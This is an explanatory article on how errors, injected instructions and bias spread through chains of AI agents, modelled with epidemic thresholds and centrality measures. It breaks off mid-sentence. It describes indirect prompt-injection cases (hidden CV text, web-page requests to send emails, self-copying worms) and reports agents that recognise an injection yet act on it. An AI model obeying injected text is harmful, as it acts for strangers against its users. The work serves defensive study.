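# How errors, injected instructions and bias spread through chains of AI models

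## What a chained pipeline is and what can spread through it

A chained AI pipeline is a group of AI models in which some models read what others have written. Most of these pipelines use large language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it. One model might read incoming documents, a second summarize them, a third decide what needs doing, and several more do it. Each model with such a role is called an agent. At each step, an agent produces an output based on its context, which is all the text it receives at that step (its standing instructions, the task, documents and messages from other agents). It may also use tools such as a search engine or an email account.

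Developers split work up like this partly because they hope a later agent will catch an earlier agent's mistakes, but the links that let one agent build on another's work can also pass those mistakes on. A wrong figure, an instruction hidden in a web page or a slanted judgement can enter at one agent and appear in the final output several steps later, reworded so much that nobody can trace it. Network science, which studies how diseases, rumours and breakdowns move through connected systems, has tools for estimating how far something will spread and which members of the network matter most. Researchers have only begun to test whether those tools work on agents that reword most of what they pass on.

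### Agents as nodes, reading as edges

A pipeline is usually described as a directed graph, in which each agent is a node and the arrows between agents are edges. *MOC* (2026), a work on communication between agents, describes a node by its role and tools, and an edge as a flow of information. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise definition of an edge that is more useful for tracing spread. An edge runs from agent j to agent i when j's output enters the context from which i writes. Edges therefore depend on which agents read each other's output, regardless of rank, so a supervising agent whose messages nobody reads has no outgoing edges.

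The adjacency matrix A records the same information as a grid of ones and zeros. The entry a<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 if it does not, so row i shows every agent that agent i reads. *MOC* reverses the order of the indices, so it helps to check each paper's convention before comparing formulas.

A pipeline can also run for several rounds, even if its edges form no loops. *OFA-MAS* (2026), a paper on designing such graphs automatically, describes this set-up. In each round, an agent's prompt combines its role, the question, the messages from upstream and a state the agent has accumulated in earlier rounds. Because of this state, a claim that reaches an agent in round one can still be in its context in round three, even though no edge leads back to that agent.

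### A six-agent example

Suppose an office uses six agents to choose a printer supplier. The Reader opens suppliers' web pages and copies out what looks relevant. The Summariser condenses the Reader's notes to a page. The Planner reads that page and writes assignments for two Workers. Worker 1 estimates the costs and Worker 2 drafts a delivery schedule. The Reviewer reads what both Workers produced and writes the recommendation.

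As a graph, this pipeline is Reader → Summariser → Planner, after which the Planner sends work to Worker 1 and Worker 2, and both send their output to the Reviewer. It has six agents and six edges, none of which leads back to an earlier agent. Everything from the outside world has to pass through the Summariser and then the Planner. The Reviewer can receive the same claim from both Workers, which look like independent sources but both get their input from the Planner.

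A variant adds one edge, Reviewer → Planner, so that the Reviewer's comments can prompt a second draft. The Planner's own words can then return to it through the Workers and the Reviewer. Mathematical models give the conditions under which text grows as it circulates.

### Common shapes

*Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private data leaks between agents, specifies which agents are linked in each standard shape, with messages flowing both ways along every link. In a chain, each agent exchanges messages with its neighbours in line. In a star, one agent, the hub, exchanges messages with all the others, which have no direct links to each other. The hub is typically an orchestrator, which hands out work and collects the results. In a tree, hubs have other hubs below them. In a complete graph, the fullest kind of mesh, every agent exchanges messages with every other agent.

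With six agents, the chain, the star and the tree each have ten directed edges, and the complete graph has thirty. The number of edges therefore distinguishes a chain from a complete graph but not from a star, even though text takes five steps to cross the chain from end to end and at most two to cross the star. Centrality measures, which score an agent by its position in the graph, are meant to quantify such differences.

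Developers mostly build pipelines with ready-made software frameworks, some of which support more than one shape. Xie and colleagues classify LangChain and MetaGPT as chains, CrewAI and LangGraph as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes, based on the configurations they tested. *MESA* (2026), a work on deciding which channels to protect first, points out that LangGraph supports conditional workflows generally and that CrewAI offers sequential processes as well as hierarchical ones. *MESA* also distinguishes the declared graph, which shows the possible messages, from the dependence observed in a particular run. If the Planner in the example decides that a job needs only Worker 1, half the lower graph is unused in that run.

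Agents with no declared edge between them can still read each other's output if they share a store, such as a memory, a file, a board or a web page. An agent that writes to the store has, in effect, an edge to any agent that reads it later, even if the writer has long since stopped running. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats shared networks and lasting application objects as sources of contact alongside explicit handoffs, with the amount of exposure depending on how they are actually used. A diagram that omits shared stores can miss most of the edges.

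### Errors, instructions and bias

Three kinds of content can travel along these edges. The simplest is an error. Xie and colleagues examine individual claims and distinguish two types of error. A factuality error contradicts the reference for the task, such as a correct answer or a verified tool result. A faithfulness error contradicts the evidence the agent had in its context, or has no support in it. One claim can be both, as when a supplier's page gives a two-year warranty and the Reader writes "five years".

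Further down the chain, though, an agent's output can be wrong and still be faithful to its evidence, because that evidence includes the messages it receives. A Summariser that repeats "five years" from the Reader's notes is faithful to its evidence. A check that compares each agent's output with its input will therefore flag the Reader and pass every agent after it.

An injected instruction is a command to an agent from someone not authorized to give it one. In direct prompt injection, the command is in the user's own prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the agent obeys a command in material it reads as data, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling a CV-scoring recruitment system to approve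 it. Some injected instructions also tell the agent to pass them on, which Lee and Tiwari named prompt infection in 2024, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

Failures can start without an attacker. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) argues that real failures often start with harmless leftovers that happen to look like instructions, such as to-do notes, formatting hints and system traces.

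Biased content is harder to identify. Suppose the Summariser calls large suppliers "established" and small ones "untested" when their records are the same. The summary may contain no false statements and no instructions, but it still makes the Planner more likely to choose a large supplier. A single run seldom reveals this, so an investigator has to compare many runs that differ only in the suspected feature, such as supplier size.

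Errors, injected instructions and bias can mix. For example, an injected instruction can tell an agent to assert something false, and later agents may receive only the false claim.

### Why a model can obey text it should only read

Conventional software keeps commands and data apart. A database program can put a customer's name in a slot that the engine never interprets as a command, whatever the customer types. Telephone networks once mixed the two by carrying control signals on the same line as the voice, so the right whistle could operate the switch. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the problem ended only when a new system moved the commands to a separate channel.

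A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, describe how the software around the model joins trusted instructions, web pages, emails and tool results into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which the same layers of the network process. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and a standard model uses the same vector for a word whether it comes from the user's instructions or a stranger's email. The model has to infer from the surrounding text which parts to follow as instructions and which to treat only as data. Developers can add markers and warnings around the untrusted part, which helps, but these are more text in the same sequence, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they create no hard boundary.

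Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this into something one can measure. Take a task s, some data d and a short extra instruction x, the probe. Put the probe once among the instructions and once among the data, and compare the model's outputs g:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here D measures how different the two outputs are, and E is the average over many examples. A score of zero means that the position of the instruction makes no difference. In practice, the test was whether a tell-tale word appeared in the output. One task was to judge whether a passage about a product launch was positive or negative, and the passage ended with a request to say what a group of crows is called. A model that treats the passage as data has no reason to write the answer, "murder". Phi-3 classified the passage correctly and then answered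 the question about crows, while Gemma-2B only classified it. None of the models tested separated instructions from data well. They date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models resist such instructions far better, but the definition still applies.

If the missing label is the cause, supplying one should help. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ASIDE* by applying a fixed rotation to the vector of every data token, so that the model can tell data from instructions at the first layer. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than in ordinary models given the same fine-tuning, without any training against attacks. On one test of injections in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. These results are decent evidence for the missing-label explanation, but the remaining successful attacks suggest that a label alone does not solve the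 problem.

*ASIDE* assumes that the software knows in advance which text is data. In a pipeline, it is unclear how to label the Planner's message to Worker 1. Worker 1 is supposed to follow the Planner's instructions, but the Planner may have copied one of them from a stranger.

### Exposure, adoption and onward transmission

An agent is exposed when the seed (the first error, instruction or biased statement) is in its context. If the Reader's notes contain the five-year warranty, the Summariser is exposed, whatever it then does.

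Adoption is more demanding. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output asserts the claim or relies on it, meaning that the conclusion would not hold without it. If Worker 1 budgets nothing for repairs in years three to five because of the false warranty claim, it has adopted the error, even if the word "warranty" doesn't appear in its figures. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it. An agent adopts an injected instruction by obeying it.

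Onward transmission happens when an agent's output carries the seed into another agent's context. It usually follows adoption, but either can happen without the other. Suppose a web page contains a request that every reader send a confirmation email. Worker 2 might follow a link to the page, send the email and never mention it to the Reviewer, in which case it has adopted the seed but not transmitted it. The Summariser might quote the request to warn the Planner about it, which exposes the Planner even though the Summariser hasn't adopted the seed. The seed may also change on the way. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tracks planted factual errors through chains of agents and classifies each error at each step as corrected, preserved, weakened or amplified.

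Models can be exposed to improper instructions far more often than they adopt them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent on a browsing task could come across a message board containing improper instructions. Both models tested found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed the instructions in 0%.

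*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Because the participants were trying hard to succeed, these rates don't estimate how often a stray sentence in a document takes over an agent.

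The evidence suggests that agents often fail to resist injections even when they detect them. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, using the internal activity of eight models just before each began to write. Given one exposed and one clean case, the best classifiers ranked the exposed case higher 93% to 98% of the time. Although this information was present in their internal activity, the models still often acted unsafely. Gupta and Tembey cite a result from the same work for one small model, Qwen3-8B. In 47% of 634 exposed turns that the classifier had flagged, the model's reasoning explicitly identified the risk, but the model took a non-defensive action anyway.

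### What each kind of evidence can establish

Xie and colleagues' mathematical model of spread assumes that each upstream agent makes a separate, independent attempt to pass the error on, with the same chance of success on every edge. Figures in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) illustrate how much assuming independence can change a result, though they concern repeated attacks on a single model. One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If fifteen attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in about 38% of cases. The measured figure was 20.0%, presumably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Independence is similarly doubtful in the six-agent example, where the Reviewer receives one claim from two Workers who both got it from the same Planner.

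Experiments can show what causes contamination to spread, because the experimenter chooses where to introduce it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) planted contamination only at the first of four agents, so any that appeared in the later agents must have reached them through a message, a tool result or a shared registry. But experiments are limited in scale. This one comprised 300 runs of a single four-agent pipeline with GPT-4o-mini in every role, so it doesn't show how several hundred agents running different models would behave. Test designers may also try to provoke the behaviour they are studying. OpenAI repeatedly revised its message board to bring out the unwanted behaviour, so the 52% result is useful for comparing two models but is weak evidence about ordinary use.

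Observation of deployed agents, including incident reports, provides the scale that laboratory studies lack, but it seldom isolates a cause because several things change at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that when a pipeline crosses from one organisation to another, the receiving organisation may not be able to see the path an error took to reach it. Incident reports are also written only when something goes wrong. A hundred incidents in pipelines with an orchestrator would not show that orchestrators are dangerous unless somebody also knew how many such pipelines had run without an incident.

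## Mathematical models of how far an error travels

The simplest model of a pipeline is a chain in which every stage has to be right. If each stage is right 95% of the time and no stage corrects another, the probability that all stages are right is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, for a ten-stage chain and about 36% for a twenty-stage chain. If each stage is right 99% of the time, these probabilities rise to about 90% and 82%.

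This arithmetic assumes that any mistake ruins the output, and that each stage has a 95% chance of being right regardless of how earlier stages went. The second assumption fails when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks never go wrong, while the other half go wrong 10% of the time at each stage. Each stage is still right 95% of the time on average, but a chain of ten stages succeeds about 67% of the time and a chain of twenty about 56%.

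Although a longer chain is more likely to contain some error, the same multiplication makes it less likely to carry a given early error to the end. If each agent adopts a false claim from the agent before it with probability 0.9, the claim survives five handoffs 59% of the time. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which studies how the preferences of AI evaluators pass from agent to agent, allows a different factor for each handoff and multiplies the factors along the path.

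### Adding correction

Now let later stages fix mistakes. At each stage, correct work goes wrong with probability e and wrong work becomes right again with probability c. If x<sub>t</sub> is the chance that the work is wrong after stage t, then

x<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − c) x<sub>t</sub> + e (1 − x<sub>t</sub>)

The error share settles at e/(e + c), where new mistakes and corrections balance. With e = 0.05 and c = 0.2, that is 20%. The gap to that level shrinks by a quarter at each stage, so a chain that starts out correct is right about 81% of the time after ten stages and 80% after twenty. Without correction (c = 0), the equation gives the earlier figures of 60% and 36%.

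The 20% figure holds only if e and c stay the same at every stage and the chance of correcting a mistake doesn't depend on its age. Both conditions are doubtful. In the printer example, the Summariser never sees the supplier's page, so it has little chance of noticing the Reader's warranty error. By the time the Reviewer sees the claim, Worker 1 has based a budget on it, so correcting the claim means redoing the budget too.

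### From a chain to a graph

In a chain, each agent reads the output of one other agent. To model agents that read the outputs of several others, Xie and colleagues track s<sub>i</sub>(t), the probability that agent i has adopted a particular false claim by round t, and calculate how it changes from round to round.

Take a single edge first. Agent j has adopted the claim with probability s<sub>j</sub>(t), and an exposure leads to adoption with probability β. Agent j therefore causes agent i to adopt the claim with probability βs<sub>j</sub>(t) and fails to with probability 1 − βs<sub>j</sub>(t). If agent i reads several agents and their attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of the separate chances of failure. The chance that at least one succeeds is

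f<sub>i</sub>(t) = 1 − Π<sub>j</sub> (1 − β a<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>j</sub>(t))

where a<sub>ij</sub> comes from the adjacency matrix (1 if agent i reads agent j). For instance, if both Workers have adopted the claim and β is 0.5, the Reviewer adopts it with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

An agent that has already adopted the claim drops it with probability δ in each round, and only an agent without the claim can newly adopt it. This gives the full equation:

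s<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = (1 − δ) s<sub>i</sub>(t) + (1 − s<sub>i</sub>(t)) f<sub>i</sub>(t)

The model has the same form as the two-state chain. The recovery rate δ corresponds to c, and a probability that depends on what the neighbours have adopted replaces the fixed error rate e.

Early on, when adoption is rare, the equation becomes much simpler. Two independent chances of 1% give a 1.99% chance that at least one succeeds, so adding the chances is almost exact. The factor 1 − s<sub>i</sub>(t) is also close to 1. What remains, for all agents at once, is

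s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

where s(t) is the list of all the agents' probabilities, A is the adjacency matrix and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged.

Each round now multiplies the list by the same matrix. Over many rounds the growth settles at a constant factor, which depends on the spectral radius ρ(A), the largest absolute eigenvalue of A. The factor is 1 − δ + βρ(A), and it exceeds 1 when

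βρ(A) > δ

This is the growth condition. A small seed grows if adoption across the network outpaces recovery.

Epidemiologists had this result well before anyone applied it to language models. *Epidemic Threshold of an SIS Model in Dynamic Switching Networks* (2015) gives the same growth factor for a disease that people can catch repeatedly. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) takes its definition of the threshold from Chakrabarti and colleagues, under which an epidemic dies out exponentially if β/δ is below 1/ρ(A) and can break out if it is above. *Scalable Estimation of Epidemic Thresholds via Node Sampling* (2020) points out that this separates the properties of the pathogen from those of the network. For a pipeline, β/δ would describe the claim and the agents that read it, while ρ(A) would depend only on which agents read which others' output.

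The simplified equation always overstates adoption, because adding up the neighbours' chances double-counts the cases in which two neighbours both succeed. Below the threshold, where it predicts that a claim will die out, the full equation must therefore predict the same. Above the threshold, the simplified equation shows only that a small seed grows at first, not how many agents end up adopting the claim.

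The condition also assumes a fixed graph, but a Planner may use different Workers from run to run. The 2015 result covers changing graphs with two-way links: the disease dies out if every graph's spectral radius is below the threshold. This isn't guaranteed for one-way links. If agent 2 reads agent 1 in odd rounds and agent 1 reads agent 2 in even rounds, a claim can circulate between them even though neither round's graph contains a loop.

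### How well the adoption model fits

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from runs with five agents and five rounds, repeated twenty times for each shape. The seed was a random codeword, and they counted an agent as having adopted it if its output contained the exact string.

| Shape | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Share of agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
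| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some reverse edges | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Complete graph | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves typically missed the observed ones by about 3 to 7 percentage points. This is a lenient test, because each curve has two adjustable parameters and only four points to match. The calculation also starts every agent at the average adoption seen after the first round, so the fit doesn't test whether the equations can reproduce where the codeword entered or the order in which agents picked it up.

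The near-zero values of δ imply that an agent almost never drops what it has adopted. If that were true of errors in general, the growth condition would hold for almost any positive β in any graph with a loop, so it would no longer distinguish risky pipelines from safe ones. Xie and colleagues offer the ratio βρ(A)/δ as a risk score but advise against using it when δ is this small. Here it would be about 59 for the complete graph and infinite for the star.

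However, these values of δ may be unreliable. An agent has no reason to dispute a meaningless codeword, though it might dispute a wrong price. Once every agent in a trial had the codeword, the trial counted as fully infected for all remaining rounds, so any later recovery would not have been recorded. Other fits in the same work also give inconsistent values of δ. For LangGraph without any defence, one fit to runs with planted malicious claims gives 0.000 and another gives 0.08. For AutoGen, the two values are 0.002 and 0.10.

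β is a problem too. If it depended only on the agents and the codeword, it would be the same in every shape, but it falls from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the complete graph. With β at 0.37, four neighbours that have all adopted the codeword produce adoption with probability 1 − 0.63<sup>4</sup>, about 84%. In the chain, a single neighbour produces 92%. It looks as if hearing the same thing from more neighbours adds much less than the independence assumption implies, and the fit makes up for this by lowering β. Anyone who measured β in a chain and applied it to a mesh would therefore overestimate the speed of spread.

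Xie and colleagues also tried a version in which exposures add up to a continuous pressure, with adoption probability 1 − exp(−βΣ<sub>j</sub>a<sub>ij</sub>s<sub>j</sub>). It fits the one-way chain much worse, probably because β is capped at 1. Under that cap, a single neighbour can cause adoption with at most 63% probability, and fitting the chain requires about 92%.

The product version was typically off by about 17 percentage points on runs with planted malicious claims in six frameworks. The fitted β was 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph, although both are star-shaped networks. The equations describe reasonably well how adoption rises and levels off, but nobody has shown that they can forecast a new pipeline from measurements on an old one. Xie and colleagues call the spectral score a heuristic for early analysis and say it is not a calibrated predictor of risk.

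### What the spectral radius measures

The spectral radius of A is the factor by which the number of routes between agents grows with each extra step. The kth power of A gives the number of k-step routes between each pair of agents, including routes that visit the same agent more than once.

In a two-way star with six agents, the hub links to five leaves and each leaf links only to the hub. Two steps therefore turn one route into five, so the number of routes grows by an average factor of √5, or about 2.24, per step. In a complete graph with six agents, every agent links to five others, so the factor is 5. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that this factor, the spectral radius, can't exceed the largest number of links any one agent has. The complete graph reaches that limit, while the star stays well below it because each leaf has only one link.

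| Six-agent pipeline | Directed edges | Spectral radius | β/δ above which a small seed grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 5 | 0 | none |
| Printer example | 6 | 0 | none |
| Printer example with Reviewer → Planner | 7 | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| Two-way chain | 10 | 1.80 | 0.55 |
| Two-way star | 10 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Complete graph | 30 | 5 | 0.20 |

Any pipeline without loops has a spectral radius of 0. With n agents and no loops, no route can be longer than n − 1 steps, because a longer one would revisit an agent. A<sup>n</sup> is therefore a matrix of zeros. If λ is an eigenvalue of A, then λ<sup>n</sup> is an eigenvalue of A<sup>n</sup>, so λ must be 0.

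The growth condition therefore never holds in a loop-free pipeline, however easily its agents adopt errors. The one-way chain in the fit has a spectral radius of 0, yet the codeword reached 92% of its agents. A spectral radius of 0 only rules out a claim feeding back on itself, so the claim can still pass through every agent once, which is enough to ruin the output.

Adding the edge from the Reviewer to the Planner lets a claim leave the Planner and return three steps later by two routes, one through each Worker. The number of routes doubles every three steps, so it grows by a factor of the cube root of 2, about 1.26, per step. With β at 0.5, the claim grows unless δ is at least 0.63. The Reader and the Summariser are outside the loop, so they don't affect the result.

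Agents also differ in how readily they drop a claim. *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) gives a sufficient condition for an epidemic to die out when each node has its own recovery rate. Applied to the Planner, the two Workers and the Reviewer, with the same rate for both Workers, it requires

δ<sub>Planner</sub> × δ<sub>Worker</sub> × δ<sub>Reviewer</sub> ≥ 2β<sup>3</sup>

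A careful Reviewer can partly make up for careless Workers. But if the Planner never drops a claim, it keeps sending that claim out. The left side is then zero, and the condition can't hold however careful the others are.

The spectral radii in *Contagion Networks* can mislead because the calculation assumes that each agent keeps its own preference in full, which adds 1 to each figure before any agent influences another. The paper reports about 1.002 for a chain of identical models and 1.402 for a fully connected group, with 1 as the boundary between fading and growth. The chain's figure implies that preferences should barely fade, but in practice they did fade. Subtracting 1 leaves about 0.002 and 0.402, which show much more clearly how little feedback the chain has.

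### Following the paths

Following the paths from the seed is a useful way to calculate how far an error travels in a loop-free pipeline. Suppose the Reader in the printer example has adopted the false warranty claim, β is 0.8 on every edge, each agent runs once and nobody corrects anything. The Summariser adopts the claim with probability 0.8, the Planner with probability 0.64 and each Worker with probability of about 0.51.

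The Reviewer's risk is harder to calculate because the Reviewer reads the output of both Workers. Two paths of four edges lead to it from the Reader. Adding their probabilities gives 2 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 82%. The product formula, which treats the Workers as independent, gives 65%. Accounting for the fact that both Workers depend on the Planner gives 56%. The simpler formulas overstate the risk more when the two paths share a longer stretch.

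A sum over paths also works for a pipeline with loops, as long as the pipeline eventually stops. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats each call to an agent as a separate node. If the Planner writes a draft, reads the Reviewer's comments and writes a second draft, it appears in the graph twice. The resulting graph has no loops, so the sum over its paths is finite without a growth condition.

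They also replace the single β with measurements of each agent. They run the same task with and without a planted error, and another model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs for each of four kinds of error. They use these scores to fit two matrices per agent. One describes how upstream differences affect the agent's input, and the other describes how differences in its input affect its output. They then combine the matrices along every path to predict how much the final output will change. They settled on about a hundred measurements per agent as practical.

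Across six workflows and three Qwen models, the predicted ranking of conditions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect. A regression straight from the planted error to the final output had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.58. Predictions of the effect's size improved much less. They were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. This is decent evidence that developers can use path sums to identify more fragile set-ups, but weak evidence that they can use them to predict how much damage to expect. Yu and colleagues checked how reliable their scoring model was, but the check does not cover the scores behind these predictions.

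### Reproduction numbers

Epidemiologists often summarise spread with the reproduction number, the average number of new adopters that one adopter causes before it recovers, which here means dropping the claim. Early spread tends to grow if this number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. If an agent has five readers, convinces each with probability 0.1 per round and holds the claim for four rounds, it causes about two new adopters. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a reproduction number and a spectral radius for unsupported claims.

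The number is an average, so individual agents can differ widely from it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured early values of 1.3 to 2.1 for attacks that copy themselves between agents, but much of one model's value came from a single agent that infected 19 others.

Some published estimates also depend heavily on guesses. *AgentWorm* (2026) combined measured attack success rates of 40% to 84% with an assumed five contacts per agent and an assumed 5% chance of recovery per cycle. The resulting reproduction numbers were 21 to 32, with about 95% of agents infected in the long run even for the most resistant model. Raising the assumed recovery chance to 50% in the same formula, with the same attack success rate, would lower that model's reproduction number to about 1.6 and the infected share to about 37%.

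A single average also fails when a pipeline mixes different types of agent. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, uses a matrix in which each entry is the expected number of new compromises that one type of agent causes in another. His illustration has networked agents, which can write to shared stores or send messages, and more isolated agents, which still read some of what the networked ones produce. The numbers are invented:

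| One compromised agent of this type | New networked agents compromised | New isolated agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The attack grows because networked agents compromise isolated ones, which compromise networked ones in turn. If it spread only within one type, it would fade, because the number within each type is below 1. Starting from one networked agent, the expected number of new compromises is 1.15 in the first generation, 1.26 in the second and 1.38 in the third. The growth factor per generation approaches the spectral radius of this matrix, 1.092.

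Matsuoka gives a general test for two types. Spread grows when bc > (1 − a)(1 − d), where a and d are the numbers within each type, both below 1, and b and c are the numbers across types. In the example, bc is 0.22, which exceeds the threshold of 0.1375. A developer could therefore stop the growth by weakening only the links between the types. The test assumes that compromised agents act independently and that plenty of uncompromised agents always remain. The second assumption won't hold for long in a pipeline of six agents.

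### Do more links always mean more spread?

Under the growth condition, whether adding links makes a pipeline more dangerous depends on what happens to the exposure carried by the existing links. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) compares two cases. If every link carries the same fixed amount of exposure, each new link adds to the total, and the reproduction number is proportional to k in a network where every agent has k two-way links. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of exposure among its readers, the reproduction number is the same for every graph in which each agent has at least one reader and all agents are equally susceptible.

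A group chat is close to the equal-exposure case, because every member reads the whole message. An orchestrator that sends each message to only one worker is closer to the fixed-budget case. A diagram of the connections between agents doesn't show which case applies.

Niu and colleagues tested the equal-exposure case with six copies of Grok 4.3. They planted a false answer in one agent and showed each agent a reliability rating for its own source and for any neighbour's report. An average of 0.67 of the first agent's immediate neighbours adopted the false answer when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. The share of exposed agents that adopted it was one third at all three link counts.

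That regularity came from the design. Grok followed the ratings in all 420 decisions, and two of the six agents had sources rated below the false report. The result confirms that more links expose more agents, but it doesn't measure how likely Grok is to accept a neighbour's answer. It also shows that a reproduction number above 1 doesn't mean an error will reach most of a small group. In the complete graph, the seed caused 1.67 adoptions on average, which was only a third of the other agents. The rest had sources rated at least as high as the false report and never adopted it.

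Chance can also make a claim die out above the threshold or spread widely below it. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven adopted the claim. In one set of runs, raising the reproduction number from 0.64 to 1.20 increased the probability of an outbreak from 4.6% to 19.6%.

Removing links also leaves agents with fewer neighbours to check their answers against. In a simplified calculation by Niu and colleagues, agents that are each right 65% of the time need 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If agents adopt errors easily enough, no network with that many links per agent stays below the growth threshold. The calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently. Agents running the same model probably share many mistakes, so the extra links would probably improve accuracy less than calculated.

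### When one exposure is not enough

All of these equations describe simple contagion, in which a single exposure can be enough to cause infection and each further exposure adds another chance. Sociologists have long studied threshold contagion, in which a person acts only once enough others have. Mark Granovetter's 1978 paper *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* imagines a crowd of 100 people. One will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two, the riot stops at a single person, although the crowd is almost identical.

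In *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), Duncan Watts applied a threshold rule to networks. Each member adopts a claim once a certain share of its neighbours has adopted it. Extra links give the claim more routes, but they also make each adopter a smaller share of its neighbours' contacts. In very dense networks, a claim that starts with a single member therefore tends not to spread.

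An adoption threshold can reverse the ranking of pipeline shapes by spectral radius. Suppose an agent adopts a claim once at least half of the agents it reads have adopted it, and never drops it. In a six-agent complete graph, which has the largest spectral radius, a claim that starts with one agent doesn't spread, because that agent is only one of the five that each other agent reads. In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it, so a claim that starts with the first agent reaches all the others. In a two-way star, a claim that starts at the hub reaches every leaf, but one that starts at a leaf doesn't spread.

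An injected instruction seems more likely to behave like simple contagion, since an agent can obey it after reading it once. A disputed fact seems closer to threshold contagion when an agent has several opinions to compare. The fits by Xie and colleagues can't distinguish between the two. Their β would fall if repeated exposures overlap, but also if agents respond to the share of their neighbours that repeat a claim. One neighbour supplies everything an agent reads in the chain, but only a quarter of it in the five-agent complete graph.

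A more direct test would give one agent five sources and vary how many of them repeat the claim. Under simple contagion with β at 0.3, adoption would be 30% if one source repeated it, 51% if two did and 66% if three did. If the agent needed half its sources to agree, adoption would stay near zero when one or two sources repeated the claim and jump when three did.

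## Centrality and influence measures applied to agent networks

The growth condition gives one answer for a whole pipeline, but a developer with time to check only one or two agents also needs to know which ones. Centrality measures are the usual tool for choosing them. Each measure uses the graph to give every agent a score. *A Survey on Centrality Metrics and Their Implications in Network Resilience* (Wan, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 60 of them. It notes that studies of network attacks mostly use two, degree and betweenness, often because these are popular and without any argument that they suit the network being studied.

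The choice of measure matters even in the printer example, where text passes from the Reader to the Summariser, the Planner, the two Workers and finally the Reviewer. Some measures rank the Planner highest and others the Reader.

### Readers, reach and distance

Out-degree is the number of agents that read agent j:

out(j) = Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>

The out-degree of agent j is the sum of column j of the adjacency matrix, since a<sub>ij</sub> is 1 when agent i reads agent j. The Planner has an out-degree of 2, the Reader, the Summariser and each Worker have 1, and the Reviewer has 0. If some edges carry far more text than others, one can add up the traffic on an agent's outgoing edges instead of counting the edges. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) similarly scores each type of agent by its share of all communication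 in the network.

Reachability is the number of agents that j's output can get to by any route:

R(j) = number of agents i ≠ j with a route from j to i

The Reader can reach all five other agents, the Summariser four, the Planner three, each Worker one and the Reviewer none.

Closeness takes distance into account. Let d(j, i) be the number of edges on the shortest route from j to i. Mark Newman's *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* (2005) defines closeness as the mean distance to every node that j can reach:

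C(j) = (1 / R(j)) Σ<sub>i</sub> d(j, i)

A low mean distance from agent j means that information spreads from j quickly. This measure works badly when edges run one way, because it averages only over the agents that j can reach. A Worker can reach only the Reviewer, one step away, so its mean distance is 1, the lowest in the pipeline, while the Reader's is 2.6. The harmonic version avoids this problem by summing 1/d(j, i) over all other agents, counting unreachable agents as zero. It gives the Planner 2.5, the Reader 2.42, the Summariser 2.33 and each Worker 1.

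These measures have more in common than their formulas suggest. All of them can be calculated from the number of agents that a seed first reaches at each step:

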